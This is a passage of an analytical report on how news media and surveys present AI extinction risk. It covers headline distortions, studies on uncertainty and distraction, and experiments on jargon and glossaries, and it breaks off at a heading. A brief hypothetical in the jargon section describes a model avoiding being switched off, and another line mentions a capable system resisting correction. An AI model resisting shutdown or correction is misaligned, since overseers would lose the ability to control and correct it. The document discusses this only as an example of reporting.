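The same survey could support opposite headlines. In it, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. That is reasonable, since a danger can be worth working on and still be overhyped, but readers of a story that gave only one figure would struggle to guess that some experts held both views.

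### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

On 8 September 2026 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that Jacob Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) quotes the post in full in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, an article on the San Francisco news site SFist.

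Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within ten years, with no conditions attached. Maxwell's headline omits "more than", and the summary adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that is missing from the post. This makes the estimate sound like a warning about what happens if nobody acts, when Hubinger was apparently allowing for whatever people will actually do.

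Several European outlets covered the post within two days. In Britain, PinkNews ran *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026), and Sky News ran *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). The Italian security site Red Hot Cyber published a report in English, *Over 10% Chance AI Could Wipe Out Humanity, Says Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In Spain, the television channel laSexta published *Uno de los 'padres' de la IA advierte* (2026), and the public broadcaster RTVE looked back on the week in *La semana en la que los investigadores de IA predijeron el fin* (González, 2026). Two French technology sites also covered the post, Journal du Geek in *« L’IA pourrait tous nous tuer »* (Olivier, 2026) and Developpez.com in *« Nous sommes vraiment convaincus que l'IA pourrait exterminer toute l'humanité »* (2026).

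| Outlet | Headline, translated where necessary and shortened | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| PinkNews | "More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans in next 10 years" | Over 10% | 10 years |
| Sky News | "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" | Over 10% | None |
| Red Hot Cyber | "Over 10% chance AI could wipe out humanity" | Over 10% | None |
| laSexta | "One of the 'fathers' of AI warns that it 'could kill all human beings in the next decade'" | None | A decade |
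| González | "The week in which AI researchers predicted the end of humanity" | None | None |
| Olivier | "'AI could kill us all': unease at Anthropic" | None | None |
| Developpez.com | "'We are really convinced that AI could exterminate all of humanity'" | None | None |

The three English headlines included Hubinger's 10% figure and the four Spanish and French ones left it out, though seven headlines are too few to establish a difference between countries. Read literally, the English wording, a "10% chance AI could kill all humans", means a 10% chance that extinction is possible. Hubinger had used "could" in one sentence and the percentage in the next, and presumably meant a 10% chance that it *will* happen. PinkNews also put its paraphrase in quotation marks, although Hubinger did not say those words in that order.

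RTVE's headline departs furthest from the estimate. Someone who gives extinction a slightly more than 10% chance thinks survival is much more likely, and has not predicted the end of humanity. The page title shown in browser tabs refers to a single researcher who predicted the apocalypse, and the page description mentions a former employee, so RTVE probably meant to attribute the prediction to Coxon. The plural in the headline attributes it to his colleagues too. LaSexta called Hubinger one of the "fathers" of AI, a title journalists usually give to Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun.

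Some summaries changed the meaning less obviously. Olivier's gives a risk of more than 10% that AI "threatens" human existence, which is less serious than ending it. In Argentina, the summary in *Era investigador de Anthropic y renunció, preocupado por la IA* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) replaces "the next decade" with "the coming years". The period matters because 10% spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, whereas 10% over the next two or three years would be an emergency.

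Hubinger considers the risk from current models low, but worries about a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. The post with the percentage does not include this view, so an outlet that reprinted only the post would have left it out. The text of news reports conveyed it fairly well. The BBC gave it in its second sentence, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Maxwell reported it too, and laSexta devoted its whole summary to it.

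None of the seven headlines, nor the summaries from RTVE and Journal du Geek, said that Hubinger was warning about future AI and considered today's low-risk. Readers who saw only those could easily think he meant the chatbots on their phones. Red Hot Cyber made this worse by opening its report with a quotation from *Terminator 2* and a picture of a humanoid robot in a ruined city. The distinction would have fit in a headline such as "Today's AI low-risk, but future AI may kill us all, says researcher".

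The BBC also told readers that Hubinger had not explained how AI might wipe out humanity. This is useful because a percentage can suggest that somebody has worked through the steps. The report then described the debate as shifting from whether AI poses a risk to how big the risk is. Numbers encourage that shift, since anyone who argues that 10% is too high has already accepted that there is a risk to measure.

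### Research on communicating uncertainty

Editors sometimes leave out uncertainty for fear that readers will stop trusting the report. Van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter tested whether uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Their five experiments involved 5,780 people and covered subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some participants read a figure on its own, while others read it with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain. One experiment ran on the BBC News website, using an article about British labour-market figures, so it reached people who had come to read the news.

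Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A range such as "between 1.2 and 1.4 million" reduced trust very little. This suggests that, in stories about extinction, an editor who prints the range of expert answers risks losing less trust than one who writes vaguely that experts disagree.

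The finding applies only partly to p(doom). Van der Bles and colleagues studied measured facts, such as the number of unemployed people, where the range comes from a known method and later data can correct the estimate. A p(doom) is a judgement about a future event and isn't based on measurement. A range from 0 to 99% might also affect trust differently from a narrow one, since readers could conclude that the experts know nothing. The experiments measured trust in the figures, but did not test whether people understood a small probability of an enormous loss or how much it frightened them.

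Research on climate reports is closer in one respect, because it concerns statements about probability. David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from the UN climate panel containing phrases such as "very unlikely", which the panel defines as a chance below 10%. Readers tended to interpret the phrases as much closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numbers beside the words reduced the misunderstanding. This supports keeping Hubinger's percentage in the story. But the climate panel bases its probabilities on observations and models that other scientists can examine, whereas readers who understand "more than 10%" still can't tell whether Hubinger is good at estimating the probability of extinction.

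Forecasters normally earn trust through their record of past forecasts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters' records mostly concern events a few months or years away, so they are weak evidence of skill at forecasting as far ahead as 2100. A reporter can state who made an estimate, what it covers and what it is based on, but cannot tell readers how often such estimates have been right.

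## Testing whether headlines about extinction distract from present harms

Many critics object to extinction stories because they believe the stories distract people from the harm AI already does. Two political scientists in Zurich tested this distraction hypothesis with 10,800 people, and their results count against it for ordinary readers. But its best-known advocates were at least as worried about distracting governments, which are much harder to experiment on.

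### The complaint

In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial compared talk of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the harm AI causes now or may soon cause, and said governments and regulators in particular should not be distracted. It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to own it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the companies. It also complained that such talk lets executives and technologists dominate the debate.

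Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". In the United States, Hanna and Bender wrote in Scientific American that AI companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises the view of some American ethicists that reporters who invite predictions of disaster do the public a disservice.

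Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, state the assumption behind the complaint most clearly. They write that political and public attention are limited, so attention given to one imagined future is "inevitably" lost to other issues. That would follow if total attention were fixed, but when AI news surged after ChatGPT's launch, newspapers evidently published more AI stories of every kind, including those about extinction and fraud. Parliaments are more constrained because they can pass only so many laws in a session.

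### Does the distraction serve industry?

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an essay for the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, goes further than *Nature* and describes the distraction as a business strategy. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking and decided to respond by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse by exaggerating a future danger, which makes current harms look small and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

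The essay's evidence is mostly about timing. When Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in March 2023, the EU was negotiating the AI Act and politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. None of the executives then paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril writes that von der Leyen pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later.

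A deliberate strategy would explain this sequence, but other explanations are possible. A company that paused alone would have lost its lead to competitors, and the letter's signatories had asked everyone to pause together. Some of them had also wanted regulation, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to avoid it. A politician may want lighter rules because she fears Europe will fall behind economically, whatever she thinks about extinction. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they secretly agreed on it.

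The essay is more convincing on how quickly European politics changed. European Commission documents from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, and two years later the Commission's president was talking about extinction. This shows that extinction became a new political subject, but not that it drew attention away from present harms.

Alarm about AI has not made AI companies popular. Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. In Germany, the president of the digital industry association Bitkom complained that "theoretical alarmism" and numerous security incidents had destroyed a lot of trust (*Not-Aus für KI*, manage it). A company might still accept being disliked in return for weaker laws, so neither report refutes Kayser-Bril, but both make it harder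 to believe that alarm is good for the industry as a whole.

### Price's reply to *Nature*

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He wrote that in risk management, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

The rule reflects the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. Emergency departments accept many false alarms so as not to miss a heart attack, and courts acquit some guilty people so as not to convict innocent ones. Wrongly heeding warnings about AI would waste some effort, but wrongly dismissing them could kill everyone. Price concludes that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to set the risk aside, and that the editors of *Nature* could not have met it because leading computer scientists such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them, though Price does not say that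 Russell is right.

Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for acceptable risk. The median answer in the AI Impacts surveys, 5%, is half a million times higher. The comparison is only suggestive, because it sets an accident rate per flight against an opinion about the future of humanity.

Price discusses an objection that philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities of enormous disasters matter, anyone with a frightening enough story can demand action. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This reply is weaker than it looks, because nobody can check those probabilities and much of the dispute is about whether to believe them.

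On distraction, Price mainly asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk. Any system of regulation will have to deal with both, and decisions made now may limit later choices. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 TIME article, doctoral researchers Brauner and Chan similarly argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

These are good reasons why people should care about both, but the distraction hypothesis is about what people do. Someone could agree with Price's article and still find that an extinction story displaces one about biased software from the front page. The "low bar" rule could even justify some distraction, if extinction is likely enough.

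### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and plans in advance so that they could not pick the most favourable comparison afterwards.

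Each experiment worked in the same way:

1. Participants were in one of four groups.
2. Three of the groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's about immediate harms and another's about the benefits of AI. The control group read no headlines.
3. Participants rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits.

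In their February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi measured capability by asking how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They then realised that this wording might mix up how probable a problem is with how serious it would be. In May they asked separately about likelihood (will it happen within ten years?) and impact (how significant would it be if it did?), and in June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

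If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | February | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.31 | 0.25 |
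| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Dozens of tests will produce a few low P-values by chance, so Hoes and Gilardi also adjusted the values to allow for that. Researchers usually want a P-value below 0.05, and only three rows of the table have one.

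Two of these three rows show that extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect is modest. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to about one reader in four moving up by one point.

The remaining one, from February, contradicts the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about extinction rated AI as *more* capable of causing immediate harms. Perhaps the headlines made AI seem more powerful in every respect, which would raise ratings of anything it might be capable of. The increase was smaller in June and no longer clearly different from zero.

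### The result that did not repeat

The fall of 0.42 in May is the best evidence for distraction. It looked strong before the adjustment but narrowly missed the usual threshold afterwards. If the effect is real, it would mean that people who had read about extinction still expected bias or job losses, but thought these would matter less compared with extinction.

In June the change was +0.11. The published P-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. That range includes a slight distraction, but not one as large as in May.

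The gap between the two results is wider than chance alone would usually produce. One difference is that half the participants in May were British, whereas everyone in June was American. British participants may have reacted differently, but Hoes and Gilardi's article gives only a combined figure for the two countries. If the Americans in May reacted as those in June did, the British ratings would have had to fall by about 0.95 points, far more than any other change in the table. Another difference is that participants rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind in May and all of them in June. June is therefore the better measurement, and it is reasonable to give it more weight.

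In June, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and benefits, even though the end of humanity would matter more than biased software. Unless the statements described something much milder than extinction, many people were probably rating how seriously they took each problem, not how bad it would be if it happened. A rise or fall in these ratings is therefore hard to interpret.

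The ratings of capability and likelihood are easier to understand. Participants rated immediate harms well above existential risks on both, and extinction headlines did not reverse that order. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. The paper's title goes further with the claim that such narratives "do not distract", whereas Hoes and Gilardi found no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

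### From a survey to a front page

Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of *The New York Times*. This was sensible, because differences between groups might otherwise have come from lively writing rather than the subject. But it also removed the qualities that critics of the press dislike most. A tabloid front-page claim that AI could wipe out humanity may affect people differently from five sober sentences on the same theme.

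Participants saw the headlines once, whereas newspaper readers in May 2023 or September 2026 read about the subject for days or weeks. A single exposure can't show whether the effect would build up or wear off. The experiments also came after the first wave of coverage, so many people in the control group had presumably read about extinction already, which would make any effect of the headlines look smaller.

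The comparison with a control group doesn't measure one form of distraction. When an editor prints an extinction story instead of one about a faulty welfare algorithm, readers miss what they would have learned about the algorithm. Testing this would mean comparing people who read about extinction with people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but in the article they discuss only the effects of the existential headlines.

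Rating scales also don't make people choose between concerns. A participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. This matters because *Nature* addressed its warning to governments and regulators in particular, and Kayser-Bril's main example is the president of the European Commission. Good evidence on politicians would have to come from parliamentary agendas, draft laws and budgets. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on the risk ratings.

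Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were American and none came from continental Europe. The experiments are still much better evidence about readers than the plausible reasoning and order of events that advocates of the hypothesis rely on. Anyone who claims that extinction headlines make the public care less about bias or job losses now has to explain why the effect is so hard to find.

### Worrying and acting

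Some people who want stronger action on AI risk complain instead that extinction messages don't work. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that years of such warnings have produced no mass movement. The four work for campaign and policy organisations, including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations. They accept that AI might cause human extinction, so they have no obvious reason to play the subject down.

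In October 2025, 1,063 Americans took a survey comparing 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs and children ranked highest, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

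The method forces one theme to come last, even if all six are persuasive. It cannot show that extinction messages put people off, or that people who preferred a message about jobs would act on it. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely connected them with politics, often feeling that it was up to them to retrain. With three messages per theme, wording also matters a great deal. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme.

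Trippenbach and colleagues explain the poor result by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they have not experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Hoes and Gilardi's results are slightly at odds with the idea that people shut out such warnings, since their participants raised their ratings of existential risk after reading a few headlines. But people can believe a warning without acting on it, so both papers could be right.

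Warnings about extinction are unlikely to distract people who pay little attention to them. In June 2025, two years after the extinction statement, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in Britain, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. Respondents ranked AI low among important problems, behind war, climate change and unemployment. When they were asked specifically about AI, everyday worries were still widespread: 60% were concerned about its effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

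### European opinion after September 2026

Those surveys came before the second wave of coverage. YouGov questioned 2,161 German voters between 11 and 14 September 2026, within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation. As the Protestant news agency epd reported in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), 64% supported a pause in developing especially powerful AI if experts had serious doubts that the risks could be controlled, and 20% did not. That condition probably raised support considerably, because it is hard to oppose a pause when the question assumes that experts have serious doubts. Still, the result suggests that the public was more receptive to such warnings than Trippenbach and colleagues had concluded a year earlier, although people who support a pause in a survey may not join a movement for one.

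Germans still worried about other dangers. In the same days, a Forsa poll for the broadcasters RTL and ntv found that a large majority saw the possible misuse of AI as a danger to democracy, according to *Umfrage: Mehrheit sieht KI als Gefahr für Demokratie* (2026). In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published after the September warnings, found that people were especially concerned about privacy and trust, and that half the population used AI every week. Privacy would probably not rank so high if extinction headlines drove out concern about immediate harms.

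The most detailed figures come from a survey of 1,006 people in Germany aged 16 and over, commissioned by Bitkom. Bitkom published the results on 10 November in *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), and IT Finanzmagazin's *Not-Aus-Schalter für alle KI-Systeme?* (2026) breaks them down by age.

| Share who agree (%) | All | Aged 16–29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity | 49 | 34 | 61 |
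| See AI as more of an opportunity than a risk for humanity | 56 | 66 | 49 |
| Feel confident about AI that plans, decides and acts on its own | 47 | 58 | 34 |

Nearly half of Germans fear that AI could wipe out humanity, though they don't necessarily expect it to. Fear of extinction has not turned the public against AI in general, as 56% see it mainly as an opportunity. Some people must hold both views, because the two figures add up to more than 100%.

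Attention to extinction also doesn't seem to have weakened the demand for regulation, though *Nature*'s editors feared it would. In the same survey, 85% wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI and 92% wanted an off switch for every AI system. But people worried about extinction ask for rules on the most powerful systems, and those rules might do little about a biased recruitment program. A survey with a separate question about rules for existing systems would better test whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms.

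None of these surveys can show how the coverage affected people. They questioned people only once, after the headlines, and the older people who fear extinction most differ from the young in many ways besides the news they read. Even a comparison over time can be hard to interpret. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among American liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. In Germany, support for the conditional pause was more evenly spread, from 61% among supporters of the far-right AfD to 72% among those of the Greens. The questions differed, so the results from the two countries are not strictly comparable. But because concern can change so differently among groups within one country, an average effect from mostly American samples is an uncertain guide to how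 Germans or Poles would react to the same headlines.

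## Testing whether definitions help readers understand

A headline can make readers more worried about AI without helping them understand it. Glossaries are supposed to help, but an editor who wants to know whether they do must first decide what counts as understanding. Someone who has looked up "alignment" might afterwards be able to:

- recognise the word in another article;
- recall what it means;
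- follow an argument that uses it, such as the argument that a very capable system with the wrong goal would resist correction;
- judge a disputed claim, such as a company's statement that its model is aligned and therefore harmless.

A glossary can help readers recognise a term without helping them reason with it or judge claims that use it. A reader who can recite the definition of "aligned" may still wrongly infer that an aligned system is harmless, when it could help a criminal. Judging well doesn't require a particular view on extinction risk, since experts who know all the terms disagree about it.

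### Measuring alarm instead of understanding

In July 2025, a working group of researchers and journalists listed how current reporting affects what people know about AI as one of several open questions. Its briefing, *AI Literacy & Communication* (2025), from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), suggests that newsrooms write explainers and sidebars they can reuse across stories. These would serve much the same purpose as a glossary, but the suggestion is based on general research about AI literacy, not on a trial with readers. None of the experiments below tested a newspaper's AI glossary either, so their evidence is indirect.

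The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes an April 2023 study in which 350 Americans each read or watched one real news item about existential risk, from outlets such as *The Economist*, CNN and Fox News. Of those given the *Economist* item, 52% showed what the organisation calls increased awareness, meaning that AI now appeared, or ranked higher, among the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction. The measure suits the Observatory's aim of raising awareness of such risks, but it can't show whether anyone followed the argument, because a reader could show increased awareness after taking in only the headline.

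Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who co-wrote the book under discussion, gave a talk on why advanced AI could cause extinction, and Kestin then questioned him. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability of catastrophe afterwards and none gave a lower one. Their confidence in their estimates also rose more than anyone else's, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

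Kestin and Soares think this rise in confidence reflects greater clarity. But it could equally mean that an hour with a fluent speaker only made newcomers feel they understood the subject. A few questions about the steps of the argument would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but the survey covered only opinions, confidence and background.

### Jargon with and without definitions

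The best-known evidence against relying on definitions is *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), an Ohio State University study of 650 American adults recruited online. Everyone read three short paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of human tissue. About half the participants read versions with ten technical terms or acronyms in each paragraph, and the rest read versions in everyday language.

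Ohio State University's press release *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* (2020) gives a technical and a plain version of one sentence. The technical version reads, "This system works because of AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction." In the plain version, the system works because of "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less ...". The plain version is much better, although "programming" omits the fact that the robot uses AI. A newspaper article about AI cannot avoid technical terms so easily.

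The researchers also gave half the participants a kind of glossary. When readers of the technical version moved the mouse over an underlined term, they saw a definition in the same words as the plain version. Readers of the plain version could see the jargon in the same way, according to Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests* (2020).

Participants rated the plain version of the paragraphs easier to read (an average of 5.27 on a seven-point scale) than the technical version (4.57). Access to definitions made no detectable difference to these ratings. This may be partly because one of the statements participants rated was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition can explain an unfamiliar term without making it feel familiar.

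People who found the paragraphs harder to read also resisted the message more, and those who resisted it saw more risk in the technologies and supported them less. Bullock and colleagues describe this as a chain that begins with jargon, but acknowledge that their data cannot prove that each step caused the next. The whole chain adds only about a tenth of a point to perceived risk on a seven-point scale.

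*The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020) reports that people who had read the jargon said they were less interested in science, less good at it and less qualified to discuss it, even when they had access to definitions. The participants were the same 650 people as in the 2019 paper, so the two papers report one experiment and do not confirm each other.

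Hillary Shulman, the 2020 paper's lead author, concludes that difficult words signal to people that they don't belong. "You can tell them what the terms mean, but it doesn't matter," she says in the press release. This overstates the case against glossaries. Bullock and colleagues did not measure comprehension, so the definitions may have helped people understand paragraphs that still felt hard. Participants had to look for the definitions, and some may never have read one. The paragraphs also contained ten technical terms in three sentences, whereas a news report about an AI company may contain one or two.

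The astrophysicist and novelist Alan Lightman told Physics Today that a writer can nearly always find a non-technical way to say something, but that a term becomes useful shorthand once the writer has defined it. The experiment supports the first point but doesn't really test the second. An editor has good reason to replace "tremor reduction" with "less shaky". "Alignment" is a harder case because readers will meet the word again in other papers, and removing it from one article won't prepare them to understand it there.

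### When jargon hides a gap

Technical terms do not always put readers off. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo report nine experiments with 6,698 people. In one, participants read circular explanations, which restate what they are supposed to explain. One such explanation was that some sweets give off light when crushed because crushing them can produce light.

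In Cruz and Lombrozo's study, people rated circular explanations unsatisfying, at about 2.8 on average. Adding jargon about "charged leptons" and "electromagnetic waves" raised satisfaction to about 3.5, although participants found the explanations no easier to understand. Even invented words such as "dryholysis" had this effect. Jargon did not make complete explanations more satisfying, and it made them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that people notice the gap in a bad explanation but assume that an impressive term fills it.

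This mistake is easy to make with AI news. Suppose a newspaper reports that a model avoided being switched off "because of instrumental convergence". The term only names the tendency of such systems to try to keep running, so it explains little about why this one did. A reader who looked up the term might rightly find the report less satisfying. An editor who judged a glossary by reader satisfaction would count this as a failure.

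Cruz and Lombrozo found that the advantage of jargon shrank either when they asked participants a follow-up question that the circular explanation could not help them answer, or when participants tried to explain the phenomenon themselves. Most participants could not or did not use the words that had impressed them. Only 22% of the explanations they wrote after reading jargon contained any.

### The easiness effect

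Plain language may also have a drawback. German psychologists have found that when a science text is easy to understand, lay readers trust their own judgement more and feel less need to ask an expert. They call this the easiness effect.

In a 2017 study by Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and co-authors, 73 German adults read articles to help an imaginary friend decide whether medical claims were true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) reports that the articles were real, some from publications for medical professionals and others from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*. After reading the popular articles, participants agreed more with the claims, were more confident and were less inclined to consult an expert. The researchers suggest that a simplified account can give "the impression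 of having already obtained a fairly complete picture" (*Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, Times Higher Education).

Those articles differed in more than vocabulary. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) made a tighter comparison in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*. They wrote an easy and a difficult version of each of four short texts about climate change. The difficult versions contained many technical terms and abbreviations, which the easy ones translated into familiar words. The participants were 43 students who firmly believed that people cause climate change. Two of the texts fitted that belief, and two attributed climate change to the sun or the earth's orbit. The table shows the students' average ratings after reading, on a scale from 1 to 7.

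| Rating | Fits belief, easy | Fits belief, difficult | Contradicts belief, easy | Contradicts belief, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Confidence in own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wish to consult an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy language made a clear difference only when the text matched what the students already thought. (One passage of the paper reverses the result for consulting experts, but the table and the discussion agree.) If AI news works the same way, a simple explainer about extinction would make people who already fear AI surer of themselves but do little to persuade those who consider the idea science fiction.

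The students were right to agree that methane emissions are a major cause of climate change. The worry is that a text of about 240 words, however clear, does not equip anyone to judge the question on their own, and that the same easy style would also make a false claim more convincing if it suited the students' beliefs.

In an experiment with 179 people, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) found that simplified animated summaries of research seemed more credible than technical ones and made viewers more confident. Showing people a video about avoiding bias beforehand made no difference. In earlier studies reviewed in their paper, *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, researchers warned readers that a topic was complex, that a claim was controversial or that fact-checkers disputed it. These warnings reduced the effect of simplification but did not remove it.

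However, the largest of these experiments, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025), could not reproduce the harmful effects of avoiding jargon. In it, 1,192 people read versions of a text with different amounts of jargon, and less jargon made the author seem more honest and better-intentioned. Differences between the texts may explain the conflicting results, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the sample was more than six times as large as Salzmann's. Editors should therefore check for overconfidence as a possible side effect of plain language, but it is not a reason to make articles harder to read.

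It is also less clear what readers would gain from consulting an expert about AI than about blood pressure. A reader who asked Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun about the risk of extinction would get opposite answers. It is still useful for readers to recognise that specialists know more, but on this subject they also need to recognise that specialists disagree.

### Feeling informed and being informed

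People tend to think they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Gaining insight through explaining?* (2021) describes a test of a similar illusion with a news article about AI. The 155 participants, all native German speakers, read how researchers use AI to predict severe weather by recognising comma-shaped clouds. Half of them then wrote an explanation for an acquaintance who knew nothing about it.

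After reading, people rated their own knowledge higher than before, though still well below that of experts. The writing task didn't bring these ratings back down, although the researchers had expected it to. People who had written an explanation even said they would rely slightly more on their own judgement.

One possible reason is that the explanations, which averaged 57 words, were often summaries of the article, so their writers may never have noticed what they could not explain. Of the 79 explanations, 62 gave a simple, settled account and only eight mentioned any uncertainty, although the article had stated that the system was 99% accurate at recognising the clouds but only 64% accurate at predicting severe weather. All the participants had passed a short multiple-choice check on the content, which shows that such a check is a poor measure of deeper understanding.

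In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, explaining did make people more realistic about circular explanations with jargon. A circular explanation gives people little to use in their own explanation, whereas the weather article gave them a story to repeat. Asking readers to "explain alignment" after reading a glossary may therefore test only whether they can repeat the entry. A better question would describe a situation that the entry does not mention.

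Surveys that ask Europeans how well they understand AI also measure only how well they *think* they understand it. Finding out what they know requires questions with right and wrong answers. The German-language experiment included both kinds of question, but the knowledge questions served to exclude careless readers, so its results don't show how much Europeans in general know.

People's ratings of their own knowledge can be badly misleading. *Gaining insight through explaining?* cites an earlier study of genetically modified food in which the people who thought they knew the most knew the least. Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2023) reports other research that links a little scientific knowledge to overconfidence. Testing what people know is harder for AI than for older subjects because researchers have not agreed on what people ought to know. CNTI finds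 agreement only that AI literacy should include both how the technology works and its ethics, and calls for properly validated tests. Until surveys use such tests, differences in scores between countries may reflect differences in the questions asked.

Explanatory articles face the same problem, and one response is to score them by what readers can answer afterwards. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) does this for computer-generated science news. Its readers are simulated, including an inattentive student who chooses "I don't know" unless the answer is obvious, so its scores can't replace a trial with people. The weaker articles were often on topic but left out a finding that something did *not* happen, a comparison between numbers or a step in how something worked. These examples are still useful to editors, since an entry on alignment can have the same fault if it leaves out resistance to correction.

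### A test for one alignment entry

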